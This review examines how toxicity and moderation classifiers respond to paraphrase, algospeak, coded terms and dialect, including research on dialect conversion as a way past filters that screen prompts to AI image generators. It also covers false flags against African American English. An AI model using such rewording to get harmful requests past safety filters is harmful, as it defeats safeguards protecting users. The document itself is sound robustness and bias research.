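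Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, built a new set of difficult examples after a 2022 update to the model and still found serious shortcomings in several categories of toxicity. Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026), in *Not-in-Perspective*, report a score of 0.93 for "not an idiot" and conclude that Perspective hasn't significantly improved since 2017. That may be true of negation, but it doesn't fit the retest of misspelt phrases.

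Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after December 31, 2026. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, demand for a standalone tool has fallen as AI has advanced. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February and isn't helping users move to another service. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) discuss what the closure means for research in *Bye Bye Perspective API*. Google updated the model without version numbers, so the results from 2017, 2018 and 2022 may describe three different classifiers, and nobody will be able to rerun the experiments after the closure.

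### Synonyms and paraphrase

A paraphrase can evade a classifier using only common, correctly spelt words. This happens when the classifier has learned to associate harm with particular words and gives too little weight to other ways of expressing the same thing. Readers still understand the message, though its tone is often milder.

*Watching the AI Watchdogs* measured how consistent four commercial classifiers are when text is reworded in two ways. The first was back-translation, in which one sentence of each text was translated into German and back into English. In the second, the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the whole comment, with no instruction to evade moderation. The texts came from four sets of public comments that mention gender, ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation, and from a fifth set of 1,147 political comments on Reddit. The table shows the lowest and highest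 change across the five sets.

| Classifier | Change after back-translation | Change after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 4.7–5.7% | 20.1–31.8% |
| Perspective | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3–14.4% |
| Google Cloud Natural Language | 2.8–6.4% | 8.8–17.4% |
| Clarifai | 1.7–2.9% | 5.4–12.8% |

These percentages probably understate how many verdicts changed. The paper's formula subtracts the share of texts flagged after rewording from the share flagged before, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 10 comments in 100 went from unsafe to safe and 8 went from safe to unsafe, the result would be 2%, although 18 verdicts had changed. Clarifai's low figures also don't prove that it is more robust than OpenAI's classifier, because a classifier that flags few comments before rewording can't lose many flags.

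When the Reddit comments that OpenAI's classifier had flagged were paraphrased, it flagged only 35% of them. Perspective and Clarifai also passed most of the Reddit comments they had originally flagged.

Some of those changes were correct. One paraphrase turned "You are a NASTY WOMAN" into "You are one fierce woman", which many people would take as a compliment. The researchers checked paraphrases of 100 harmful Reddit comments by hand and judged 16 harmless. For the other datasets, they judged 19 of 200 harmless. If the 16% rate also holds for the comments that OpenAI's classifier had flagged, correct changes could explain at most 16 of the 65 percentage points. The classifier would then have missed harmful paraphrases of about half the flagged comments, even though nobody had searched for wording that would pass.

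### Algospeak

An algospeak term has its meaning only because users have agreed on it, whereas a synonym already has roughly the right meaning in a dictionary. Some terms are new words, such as "unalive", and others are ordinary words with a new use, such as "accountant" for a sex worker. Classifiers miss both kinds because their training data contained few or no examples of the new meaning. Regular users understand the terms, but outsiders may not. The actress Julia Fox left an unsympathetic comment on a TikTok post about "mascara" without knowing that the word stood for sexual abuse there, and later apologised.

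New words are probably easier for a classifier to learn than existing words used as code. "Unalive" has hardly any other use, so once the training data includes enough examples, it is about as informative as "kill". With "accountant", the classifier has to use the rest of the post to tell whether the word refers to sex work. If, say, 3 in 100 posts containing the word did, a filter that blocked it would wrongly block 97 posts for every 3 it was meant to catch. Large language models have an advantage because they can use context. Researchers reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could often identify what algospeak meant, especially when given example sentences.

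Algospeak protects some harmful activity. Anti-vaccination groups on Facebook renamed themselves as dance or dinner parties to avoid the company's misinformation rules. Members know what the groups are about, but a filter that checks group names does not flag them. Communities that encourage anorexia also use substitute words.

Other people use the same kind of language for legitimate reasons, such as writing about surviving sexual violence, supporting people who self-harm or educating others about sex. Platforms generally allow these discussions, but a classifier that has learned to associate the topic with harm may flag them anyway, and a substitute word prevents this. The same word can therefore appear both in posts that encourage suicide and in posts that try to prevent it, so a platform that bans the word penalises both kinds of writer.

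It is much less clear how often users face the penalties they fear. In a 2022 poll, nearly a third of American social media users reported using emojis or alternative phrases to get round moderation. Nineteen TikTok creators told interviewers that the platform's moderation seemed random, was often wrong, and was biased against marginalised communities. A TikTok spokeswoman told The New York Times in November 2022 that such fears were misplaced, and said that many popular videos deal with subjects related to sex.

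Both sides have weak evidence. Popular videos about sex show that TikTok doesn't block the subject entirely, but it could still be limiting the reach of many others. A creator whose video gets few views can't tell whether the platform limited its reach or people weren't interested. To find out, someone would have to post many pairs of videos that differ only in the sensitive word, from comparable accounts. TikTok reported removing 150 million videos between July and September 2024, of which automated systems had flagged 120 million, but those totals don't show whether any particular word triggers a penalty. Creators who believe that a word does will avoid it either way.

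### How bans create new vocabulary

In 2012, after press reports about online communities that promote eating disorders, Instagram stopped returning search results for some of their most common tags, though people could still post them. For other tags, it kept the search results but added warnings and links to help. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) describes a study, led by then doctoral student Stevie Chancellor, of 2.5 million posts from these communities between 2011 and 2014.

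Users mostly replaced the banned tags with slightly different spellings. The 17 moderated terms had an average of 40 variants each, and one had 107. A search that had once returned a single tag now returned dozens. Instagram enforced the ban with a word list, so each new spelling was allowed until a moderator added it. The variants had to stay close to the original so that sympathetic strangers could recognise them.

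Posts with the new tags received 15 to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the originals. They also mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts in the wider eating-disorder community. The Georgia Tech researchers conclude that the ban made matters worse, but the comparison can't establish this, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that users changed their vocabulary. People who learned the new tags may already have been the most committed members, and they could have given each post more likes even if the total audience had shrunk. To isolate the ban's effect, the researchers would have needed a similar community whose tags Instagram had left alone.

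Community members may also keep a spelling after it stops getting past a filter if they value it as a sign of belonging, much as some people now use "unalive" in conversation. In *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) studied over two million Instagram posts from the same kind of community and found that unusual spelling became more frequent over time. They note that distinctive language helps a community build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders.

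A ban therefore changes the language it was designed to block. On Instagram, a count of banned tags would have shown a large drop and looked like a success, even though the community continued under other tags. Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable and putting links to help organisations on the results page. Users would then have less reason to invent new tags, so the platform would know where to put the links. *The romanticisation of mental health problems in adolescents and its implications*, a research review, reports similar advice that platforms should show users more recovery content and try to detect new variants before they spread.

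### Coded terms

A coded term, or dog whistle, is an expression that seems ordinary to most people but has a second meaning for a particular audience. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, trace the practice to American politics and describe how it spread to social media, where it helps people evade hate speech detection and deny hateful intent. Unlike algospeak users, who generally want their readers to understand them, people who use dog whistles may want most readers to miss the second meaning.

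Suppose the members of a forum start using "teapots" for an ethnic group, and one of them posts "Too many teapots on the bus again". The words tokenize normally and the grammar is normal. A stranger would find the sentence odd but harmless, while the other members would recognise the hostility at once. Unlike a misspelt insult, the sentence doesn't contain enough information for an outsider, or a classifier that receives only the text, to work out what it means.

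Better training can't completely solve the problem of coded terms, because a classifier that uses only the text has to give identical texts the same verdict. Suppose a fraction *q* of the people who post a particular sentence mean it in the coded sense. The classifier misjudges a fraction *q* of those posts if it passes the sentence and 1 − *q* if it flags it, so its error rate on that sentence is at least the smaller of the two. If 30% of users mean a phrase as an attack, the classifier will be wrong at least 30% of the time. To do better, it needs other information, such as the forum, the earlier posts in the thread or the replies. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) likewise recommends that moderation systems take context into account.

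Many sentences contain more clues than the one about teapots, and a language model can use them if it has learned the term. Kruk and colleagues used language models to separate coded uses from ordinary ones and collected 16,550 examples they consider reliable. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* found that GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, could name some dog whistles and explain their hidden meanings, though people had to check its answers. The paper attributes this ability mainly to the model's training data. If that data included websites that explain the terms, the model may have learned the explanations without being able to infer a term's meaning from its use alone.

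New terms are harder to detect because nobody has explained them yet. *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024) tested whether existing systems could find emerging dog whistles in social media posts, and the systems failed to achieve meaningful results. Once a term appears in enough glossaries for a model to learn it, outsiders can look it up too, so the people who relied on its obscurity have a reason to replace it.

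## What changes when a message is put into another dialect

Unlike someone using a coded term, a person who changes dialect doesn't depend on a secret. The topic and most of the words can stay in plain view while the grammar becomes less familiar to the classifier. Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues (2026), in *DIA-HARM*, call dialect a "natural adversarial perturbation" and suggest that it could let disinformation past detectors. Spelled out, the argument that dialect can be a bypass has four premises:

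1. A dialect shift keeps the message.
2. Classifiers respond to the surface form of a text as well as to its message.
3. Their response to dialect turns correct flags into misses.
4. This happens often enough to matter.

The experiments with misspelling and paraphrase already support the second premise. They don't establish the third, because a classifier that reacts to dialect might flag more texts instead of fewer, and *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) found filters that erred in each direction. The first premise, that the message stays the same when the dialect changes, needs testing here because the others matter little if it is false.

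### Dialect as grammar

A dialect has rules, and its speakers notice when someone breaks them. The table gives a few harmless examples from AAE, colloquial Singapore English, and Jamaican English.

| Feature | Dialect | Example | SAE equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual action | AAE | She be working | She's usually working |
| No form of "be" | AAE | She working | She's working |
| No "-s" on the verb | AAE | She like tea | She likes tea |
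| Multiple negation | AAE | I don't want no tea | I don't want any tea |
| Completed action | Singapore English | I eat already | I've eaten |
| Dropped pronoun | Singapore English | Tomorrow cannot come | I can't come tomorrow |
| Particle | Singapore English | The soup very nice lah | The soup is very nice ("lah" adds friendly emphasis) |
| Ongoing action | Jamaican English | Di pikni a sleep | The child is sleeping |
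| Past action | Jamaican English | Mi did see dem | I saw them |
| Negation | Jamaican English | Mi nuh know | I don't know |

The first two rows show a distinction that SAE verbs don't make. "She be working" describes a habit, so an AAE speaker explaining why someone can't come to the phone could say "She working" but wouldn't normally say "She be working". There is also a rule for leaving out "is". AAE speakers can generally omit it only where SAE speakers can shorten it to "'s", so they can say "She working" but not "I know where she".

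Slang is vocabulary, so people can use the latest slang in Standard American English sentences or speak African American English without any slang. Typing errors follow no grammar, and the writer would usually correct them on a second reading. Learners' errors can be regular, particularly when learners carry over a pattern from their first language, but learners haven't yet mastered the grammar they are aiming at, whereas dialect speakers have mastered the grammar of their dialect.

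Some evidence suggests that language software also represents dialect and typing errors as different kinds of change. Kim and colleagues used CLIP, a model that turns text and images into vectors, to measure how far each SAE text moved when it was put into dialect. They then added random typing errors to the original until it had moved equally far. For all five dialects tested, the dialect change and a set of typing errors moved the text in less similar directions than two separate sets of typing errors did. The differences were small, at 0.02 to 0.12 on a scale where identical directions score 1.

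Speakers don't use every feature of their dialect in every sentence. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) describes a dialect as a range of grammatical options that people use or leave out depending on the situation. The same person may write "She working" to a friend and "She is working" to an employer. Realistic test text therefore needs the right features in the right amounts, which is hard to produce automatically.

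### Conversion by rules

Researchers obtain dialect text by applying grammatical rules, by asking a language model to convert it, or by paying speakers to write it.

Multi-VALUE is the main rule-based program. It covers 50 English dialects and draws on eWAVE, an atlas in which linguists recorded 235 grammatical features of English varieties and how common each one is. Ziems and colleagues wrote rules for 189 of those features. The program first labels each word in an SAE sentence with its part of speech and its grammatical relation to the other words. It then rewrites any construction that a rule covers.

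One rule produces a passive construction found in Singapore English. The program turns "The boy was scolded by his teacher" into "The boy give his teacher scold". It keeps the subject, inserts "give", then adds the person who did the scolding and the plain form of the verb. Someone who knows only SAE might take the result for nonsense, or think that the boy scolded the teacher.

The program applies a feature every time if eWAVE lists it as obligatory, 60% of the time if it is moderately common and 30% of the time if it is rare. If a sentence has three places for moderately common features and the program decides on each separately, it will make all three changes in 22% of cases and none in 6%. A real speaker's choices are probably more closely linked, because a formal setting discourages many features at once.

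To check the rules, 72 people looked at about 19,000 sentence pairs and marked changes that seemed ungrammatical in their own dialect. Of the 92 rules they covered, 74 were right more than 95% of the time. Whole questions were less accurate, as one would expect when errors accumulate. Speakers accepted 82.7% of the reading-test questions converted into Chicano English, a variety spoken in Hispanic communities in the US, and 66.1% of those converted into Indian English. If a question contains eight changes, each with a 95% chance of being right, all eight will be right 66% of the time.

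The reviewers also spoke only ten of the program's 50 dialects. Only one reviewer spoke the urban variety of AAE, and none spoke Singapore or Jamaican English. They judged grammar, not meaning, so they could have approved a change that produced a grammatical sentence with a different message.

Multi-VALUE does not cover vocabulary or creoles, which have their own vocabularies. This particularly affects Jamaican English, because Jamaicans' speech ranges from a standard variety to a creole that many linguists class as a separate language. Multi-VALUE's Jamaican English keeps mostly SAE words, while a language model's version may begin "Likkle gyal siddung a dining table", as one prompt from Kim and colleagues does. Two tests of "Jamaican English" can therefore give a classifier very different texts.

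### Conversion by a language model

A language model can change vocabulary and phrasing as well as grammar. In *EnDive*, Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o three example sentences in each of five dialects and asked it to rewrite SAE test questions in the same dialect. The dialects were AAE and Chicano, Indian, Jamaican and Singapore English. Native speakers then rated 120 randomly chosen conversions from 1 to 7 for how well they kept the meaning. The averages ranged from 6.19 for Singapore English to 6.45 for Indian English, and the ratings for natural wording were similar.

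GPT-4o also converted texts that Multi-VALUE's rules could not. In the same comparison, Multi-VALUE completed every AAE conversion but only about 42% of the Indian, Jamaican and Singapore versions of a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. For a set of programming tasks, it completed under 12% in every dialect except AAE. Three language models used as judges nearly always chose GPT-4o's versions over Multi-VALUE's. This is weaker evidence than the speakers' ratings, because one judge was GPT-4o itself and the other two may have similar biases about what a dialect looks like.

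A conversion can also be rated highly for preserving meaning because it changed very little. Gupta and colleagues discarded conversions that overlapped too closely with the original, and for Indian English this removed 60% of the Wikipedia questions and 70% of one set of logic problems. Kim and colleagues used the same method with a newer model, GPT-5.4, but left out this filter. Their Indian English versions of harmful prompts had an average CLIP similarity to the originals of 0.97, compared with 0.70 for Jamaican English. If a classifier treats an Indian English prompt like its SAE original, it may be robust to dialect, but the two texts may also be nearly the same.

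Other conversions change too much to isolate the effect of grammar. The study's prompts are requests to an image generator. In one harmless SAE prompt, a boy on a skateboard performs a "dynamic jump trick", and in the AAE version he is "doing a sick jump trick and stuff". Another conversion turned a "minimalist bedroom" into a "plain lil' bedroom" and added that the bed was "all messed up". These versions add slang, informal spelling and vague filler to the dialect grammar, so they aren't strictly matched pairs. If a classifier labels the two versions differently, any of these additions could be responsible.

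The converting model's refusals narrow the test further. Kim and colleagues aimed for 200 prompts in each of 14 harmful categories, but kept only those that GPT-5.4 converted into all five dialects. They ended up with 2,216 prompts instead of 2,800 because some categories were too small to begin with and GPT-5.4 refused to convert some prompts, particularly sexually explicit and violent ones. The test therefore provides less evidence about how filters treat the most extreme requests.

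### Writing by speakers

*One Language, Many Gaps* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReDial, a set of 1,216 matched pairs. The researchers hired AAE speakers to rewrite questions from seven tests of mathematics, logic, programming and planning, with programmers rewriting the programming tasks. The speakers then checked and edited each other's versions to sound natural. People who didn't speak AAE checked that the numbers, conditions and technical details had survived, and GPT-4o looked for errors they had missed. A person reviewed everything GPT-4o flagged before a text could fail. The speakers revised faulty versions until they passed.

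The rewritten questions have the same answers as the originals, so a model's results are easy to compare. Average accuracy across all the models tested fell from 60% on the SAE questions to 53% on the AAE ones. Lin and colleagues tried to reproduce the drop artificially by adding typing errors to the SAE questions and by applying rules for AAE grammar. Both methods lowered the scores, but the grammar rules lowered them less than the speakers' versions did, even when applied most heavily. On large models, the typing errors also lowered scores less than the speakers' versions did.

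Part of the reason is that speakers changed whole phrases. For example, one AAE version of a question used "wrap it up" where the SAE version used "encode the answer". The tokens "up" and "in" were among those that best distinguished AAE versions from SAE ones, though no list of AAE grammar would include them. The frequency of such tokens in a question predicted GPT-4o's failures somewhat better than a count of 12 well-known AAE features.

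Ziems and colleagues had found the opposite in Indian English, where rules slightly exaggerated the effect of dialect. BERT scored 77.2 on SAE questions, 70.8 on the program's Indian English versions and 72.3 after speakers corrected those versions. The two results are compatible because the speakers had different tasks. The Indian English speakers corrected the program's output, so their versions probably contained few phrasings that the rules lacked, whereas the AAE speakers started from SAE and could rewrite it as they liked.

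Some of the models' mistakes on ReDial involved ordinary dialect grammar. A model could treat the two negatives in "He don't take no breaks" as cancelling out and conclude that he does take breaks. AAE speakers would understand the sentence at once, so its meaning survived the change of dialect even though the model misread it. A test of the first premise has to distinguish such misreadings from cases where the rewriting itself changed the meaning.

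### Whether the meaning survives

The changes made by converting a message into another dialect matter for experiments that use converted text, and for anyone who runs a message through a conversion program hoping to evade a filter. They hardly matter for people who write in their own dialect, since they aren't converting anything.

Lucas and colleagues used Multi-VALUE to convert true and false claims, mostly from news and social media, into 50 dialects. They kept 194,960 of the 208,056 converted samples after automatic checks. One check was BERTScore, which compares the word vectors of two texts and is near 1 when they match closely. It averaged about 0.83 for human-written texts. An automatic measure of factual consistency averaged 0.90.

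Those figures can look reassuring even when a text has lost a short word that matters, because almost everything else still matches the original. In one Newfoundland English example, travel restrictions that were "more difficult to enforce than limits placed on travelers" became "like more difficult to enforce limits placed travelers", which loses the comparison because "than" is missing. In another, bars that had been "among the higher risk places" for catching a virus became "the higher risk places". Some dialects do drop prepositions, and the program may have deleted "than" and "among" because it treated them as prepositions. Such an error can change the correct answer when the task is to tell true claims from false ones.

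A further measure, feature accuracy, asks whether the changes belong to the dialect at all. A language model lists every difference between the original and the converted text and compares each one with eWAVE's records. The score is

feature accuracy = valid dialect changes / all changes

Feature accuracy averaged 0.196 for texts by people and 0.101 for texts by AI. By this measure, about four in five changes to the human texts weren't features of the target dialect. Nigerian English had the highest score for human texts, at only 0.46. About a third of the human texts that passed the filter had no valid dialect feature. They passed because the filter set no minimum for feature accuracy.

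The figure of 0.101 for AI texts is probably too low. Lucas and colleagues' scores for individual dialects average about 0.19, and several of their other overall scores for AI texts are also about half the average of the individual dialect scores. The overall averages may count missing texts as zeros. The language model that judged the changes may also have rejected some genuine features, since speakers accepted most of Multi-VALUE's rules when they checked them one at a time. But errors such as applying a rule in the wrong place, deleting "than" or cutting the number from "covid-19" would also lower the score, and the published examples contain such errors.

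The worst example is in the paper's first figure, where the SAE question is how the writer can develop malware to exploit vulnerabilities in antivirus software. The version labelled "Welsh" reads "How can She in antivirus software develop malware to exploit vulnerabilities?" The program has replaced "I" with "She" and moved "in antivirus software" away from the vulnerabilities it described. Welsh English has its own ways of reordering a sentence, but they don't include changing the first person to the third.

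If a classifier let this sentence through, it still wouldn't be a bypass, because a bypass has to keep the message intact and a reader here has to guess who wants to do what. Bad grammar alone doesn't rule out a bypass, since people can understand many broken sentences. A post has to be understood by its intended readers, while a prompt has to get the AI system behind the filter to produce what the writer wanted.

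Garbled texts can distort a measured bypass rate in either direction. Suppose a classifier correctly flags 100 SAE texts, a program converts them all into another dialect, and 20 of the conversions pass. Speakers of that dialect then find that 30 of the 100 conversions are garbled.

| | Readable texts that pass | Garbled texts that pass | Apparent bypass rate | Rate among readable texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
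| Garbling helps texts through | 8 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 20% | 11% |
| Garbled texts still trigger flags | 18 of 70 | 2 of 30 | 20% | 26% |

Lucas and colleagues argue that their results are a lower bound because natural dialect differs from Standard American English in more ways than their rules cover. That could be true of the dialect features, but some of the measured effect may come from damaged text, so the results as a whole are not necessarily a lower bound.

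Kim and colleagues used back-translation to check whether the dialect prompts kept their original meaning. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, turned each prompt back into Standard American English (SAE), and automatic judges compared the result with the original. Both texts were then in SAE, so any bias the judges had against dialect couldn't affect the comparison. Of 23,067 pairs, the content judge rated 98.46% as the same and 0.065%, about 15 pairs, as different. It gave inconsistent answers on the rest. A separate judge gave both versions the same harmfulness rating on a five-point scale in 95% of cases.

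This is much better evidence than a word-matching score, but it can miss errors. Given a clumsy sentence, a capable model may work out what the writer probably meant and return clean SAE, so the damage never appears in the comparison. This weakens Kim and colleagues' argument that the test is conservative because two translations introduce more errors than one. No native speakers took part, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their check can't show whether the prompts sound natural or reproduce stereotypes.

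They also checked whether the image generator still produced the same kind of picture, which is close to what someone evading a filter would want. With the filters off, they generated pictures from both versions of each prompt and compared them using CLIP. For harmful prompts, the similarity ranged from 0.72 for Jamaican English to 0.89 for Indian English, while pictures from two unrelated SAE prompts in the same category averaged 0.58. The dialect versions therefore seem to have kept most of the content. The lower score for Jamaican English could mean that the conversion altered the request or that the generator handled the dialect less well.

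The speakers' ratings in EnDive and the repeated checks behind ReDial are the best evidence that a message can keep its meaning when it is put into another dialect, but both cover school problems, programming tasks and similar material. Lucas and colleagues know of no collection of disinformation originally written in a dialect other than SAE. Experiments on disinformation in other dialects therefore have to use converted text, and a speaker of the dialect should read the texts that get past moderation before they are counted as bypasses.

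## Why dialect often triggers false alarms

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective, a toxicity classifier, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. In African American English (AAE), the second sentence is an ordinary way of saying the first, because "his ass" can simply mean "him". A classifier that judged only the message would give the two sentences nearly the same score, so the example supports the second premise, that classifiers respond to surface form. But the AAE version scored higher, and someone evading a filter would want a lower score.

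### How a classifier learns to associate dialect with harm

The association can start when researchers choose which posts to collect. Abuse is rare on Twitter, so researchers built most early datasets by searching for suspect words. In 2017, Thomas Davidson and others used a public list of hate speech terms to build a widely used set of 24,783 tweets, called the Davidson dataset here. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) acknowledge in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* that the search over-sampled AAE tweets because some of those terms are common in AAE. The search would also have missed most everyday AAE. Annotators labelled 77% of the collected tweets as offensive, 6% as hate speech and only 17% as neither.

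A second problem is that annotators tended to label tweets offensive or abusive more often when the tweets resembled AAE. Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's resemblance to AAE with a program that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and census data about where they came from. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, resemblance to AAE correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the Davidson dataset and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the Founta dataset, a set of about 100,000 tweets from 2018.

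The AAE tweets might really have been ruder, so these correlations don't prove that annotators misjudged dialect. To test this, Sap and colleagues had three groups of online workers rate the same tweets. One group saw only the text, another was also told the likely dialect, and the third was asked to consider the author's likely race.

| What the workers knew | AAE tweets rated offensive to someone | AAE tweets rated offensive to the worker |
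|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Text and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Text and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The tweets were the same in every row, so differences in content can't explain the drop from 42.5% to 33.1%. The lower figure isn't necessarily right, because workers may have held back to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, the same tweet can get a different label depending on what the annotator knows about its writer and on who the annotator is. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a later experiment by Sap's group, in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

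Training then turns the labels into weights. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of offensive and harmless tweets, and "finna", an AAE word for "about to", occurs in 80 offensive tweets and 20 harmless ones. (These numbers are invented.) A simple classifier that treats each word separately adds

ln(80/20) ≈ 1.39

to *z* whenever a text contains the word. If "finna" had occurred in 50 tweets of each kind, it would add ln(50/50), which is zero.

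Now suppose "tryna" ("trying to") has the same counts, and someone posts "I'm finna be late, tryna find my keys". If the rest of the sentence gives a *z* of −0.5, the score without the two dialect words is 0.38. With them, *z* rises to 2.27 and the score to 0.91, so a filter with a threshold of 0.80 flags the post. Neither word is rude. The annotators may have been reacting to other words in the training tweets, but the classifier also learned to associate "finna" and "tryna" with the offensive class.

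Sap and colleagues found this pattern in classifiers they trained on the two datasets. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the classifier trained on the Davidson dataset flagged 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white Americans. The classifier trained on the Founta dataset had false alarm rates of 26.0% and 4.5% for the label "abusive".

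### Too little harmless dialect text

More harmless examples would weaken the association. If the training set in the example gained 60 harmless tweets containing "finna", the two counts would be equal at 80 each, and the word would add nothing to the score.

There is some evidence that classifiers can learn to recognize harmless uses of rude words from enough examples. Sabadin and colleagues cite results from HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate speech classifiers. Four models correctly classified almost all of the harmless swearing but only 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed slurs, which are slurs that the targeted group has adopted for friendly or proud use. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the training data had plenty of harmless swearing but few reclaimed slurs.

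Harmless AAE is scarce even in the huge text collections that developers use to train language models. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 of these collections and estimated that AAE made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in nearly all of them. Developers also use automatic filters to remove low-quality or toxic text, and 13 of 16 such filters were more likely to remove AAE than the English typical of white Americans. A toxicity filter that wrongly removes harmless AAE therefore removes examples that later models need to avoid the same mistake.

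The text that remains after filtering often isn't everyday AAE. In the filtered version of C4, a widely used collection, about 12% of the documents identified as AAE overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. Three AAE speakers also read a sample from it and thought that 51% of the texts in which they recognised AAE features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some of these texts came from companies imitating AAE in their marketing.

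The bias against AAE more likely comes from the labelled examples and how annotators labelled them than from scarcity alone. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) argues that classifiers associate dialect with toxicity because both are unusual in the training data. But a word that never occurs in labelled examples has no learned connection with either class, so it could raise or lower the toxicity score. Dialects with almost no labelled examples may therefore not show the same pattern as AAE.

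### Swear words and grammar

Davidson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each of five datasets, including the two above. They ran the classifiers on tweets from two groups of people, those who mostly wrote in language associated with Black Americans and those who mostly wrote in language associated with white Americans. In nine of the eleven categories of harm, the classifiers flagged significantly more of the first group's tweets. The table shows one category from each dataset.

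| Training dataset and category | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Founta, abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Waseem, sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Waseem and Hovy, sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Golbeck, harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |

To check whether these gaps arose simply because one group used certain words more often, Davidson and colleagues repeated the comparison on tweets containing "bitch" and on tweets containing the variant of the n-word that many Black Americans use among friends. Most of the gaps shrank and a few reversed. Among tweets with the n-word variant, the classifier trained on the Davidson dataset labelled 58% of Black-aligned tweets as hate speech, compared with 65% of white-aligned ones, and nearly all the rest as offensive. A platform that removed both categories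 would take down over 99% of these tweets in each group, so the dialect of the rest of the tweet would have almost no effect on whether it was removed.

The two words account for only part of the original gap, though. They appeared in roughly 4% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.7% of white-aligned ones, a difference of about 3 percentage points. The same classifier's gap for hate speech and offensive language combined was about 14 points. Other swear words and harmless features of AAE could each explain some of the remaining 11 points.

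Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these explanations in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*. They trained two BERT classifiers, one on the Davidson dataset and one on the Founta dataset, and ran them on 50,000 AAE tweets. They then replaced the swear words in about 6,000 tweets with milder words of similar meaning. The share that the first classifier labeled offensive fell from 96% to 64%, and the share that the second labeled hateful or abusive fell from 96% to 57%.

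Swear words therefore made a large difference, but the reworded tweets still had a high flag rate. The first classifier called only 28% of all the AAE tweets offensive, less than half the rate for the reworded ones. Some of the remaining flags may be due to imperfect replacement, since only 78% of the 50 reworded tweets that Harris and colleagues checked by hand had lost every swear word and kept their meaning. Other tweets may have been flagged because they were still about quarrels or insults, even with milder words.

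To test the effect of grammar, Harris and colleagues looked for tweets containing phrases typical of four AAE constructions, such as habitual "be" and multiple negation. The first classifier labeled between 25% and 29% of each group offensive, about the same as for AAE tweets overall. They conclude that these constructions appear to have little effect. However, they compared AAE tweets only with other AAE tweets, which could contain different dialect features. If all AAE grammar raised scores by a similar amount, this comparison wouldn't detect it. They recommend that future work compare each construction with its SAE equivalent.

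A swear word can also be part of a dialect's grammar. In Perspective's example, "his ass" stands in for a pronoun, which is a feature of AAE grammar. A speaker can't replace the swear word without giving up the construction.

### Whether the tweets differed in content

Most of these comparisons use different tweets for each dialect. If the AAE sample contained more insults, even a perfect classifier would flag more of it. Davidson and colleagues say they can't rule this out. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than another, and note that testing this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms.

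Ghimire's newer benchmark has the same weakness. It runs 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 SAE tweets through toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for SAE. Ghimire gives the ratio as 1.8, but it is closer to 1.9. For "identity hate", the AAE average was 8.8 times the SAE average, but still only 0.046. Ghimire calculates false alarm rates as if all 20,000 tweets were harmless, but nobody checked them. The median AAE toxicity score was only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets must have pulled up the average, and some of those may have been abusive.

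The program used to identify dialect strengthens the objection. Sap, Davidson, Harris and Ghimire all used the same program or tweets it had sorted, and it relies mainly on vocabulary. If it treats a swear word as a sign of AAE and the classifier treats the same word as a sign of abuse, tweets labelled AAE will be flagged more often even if grammar has no effect. The program can also mislabel text as AAE. When Deas and colleagues showed AAE speakers the web documents it rated most likely to be AAE, the speakers found AAE features in only 23%. It probably does better on tweets, which it was trained on.

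Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, sorted the tweets in the Founta dataset by topic. Some topics were more common in AAE tweets, and tweets on those topics were more likely to be labeled abusive. This is consistent with the objection, but also with biased annotation, because annotators could have misjudged tweets on those topics.

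Sap and colleagues got their 46.3% and 9.0% by comparing only tweets labelled harmless, which answers part of the objection. The labels may be biased, but if annotators were too ready to call AAE offensive, the AAE tweets they still labelled harmless should have been especially mild, and the classifier's 46.3% false alarm rate would be harder to excuse.

It is better to compare texts that have the same message. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (2024) compares utterances of similar meaning by African American and other speakers. In several cases, models scored the African American speakers' versions as more toxic or more negative in sentiment. Utterances with similar meanings can still differ in tone, and matched pairs are designed to remove that difference.

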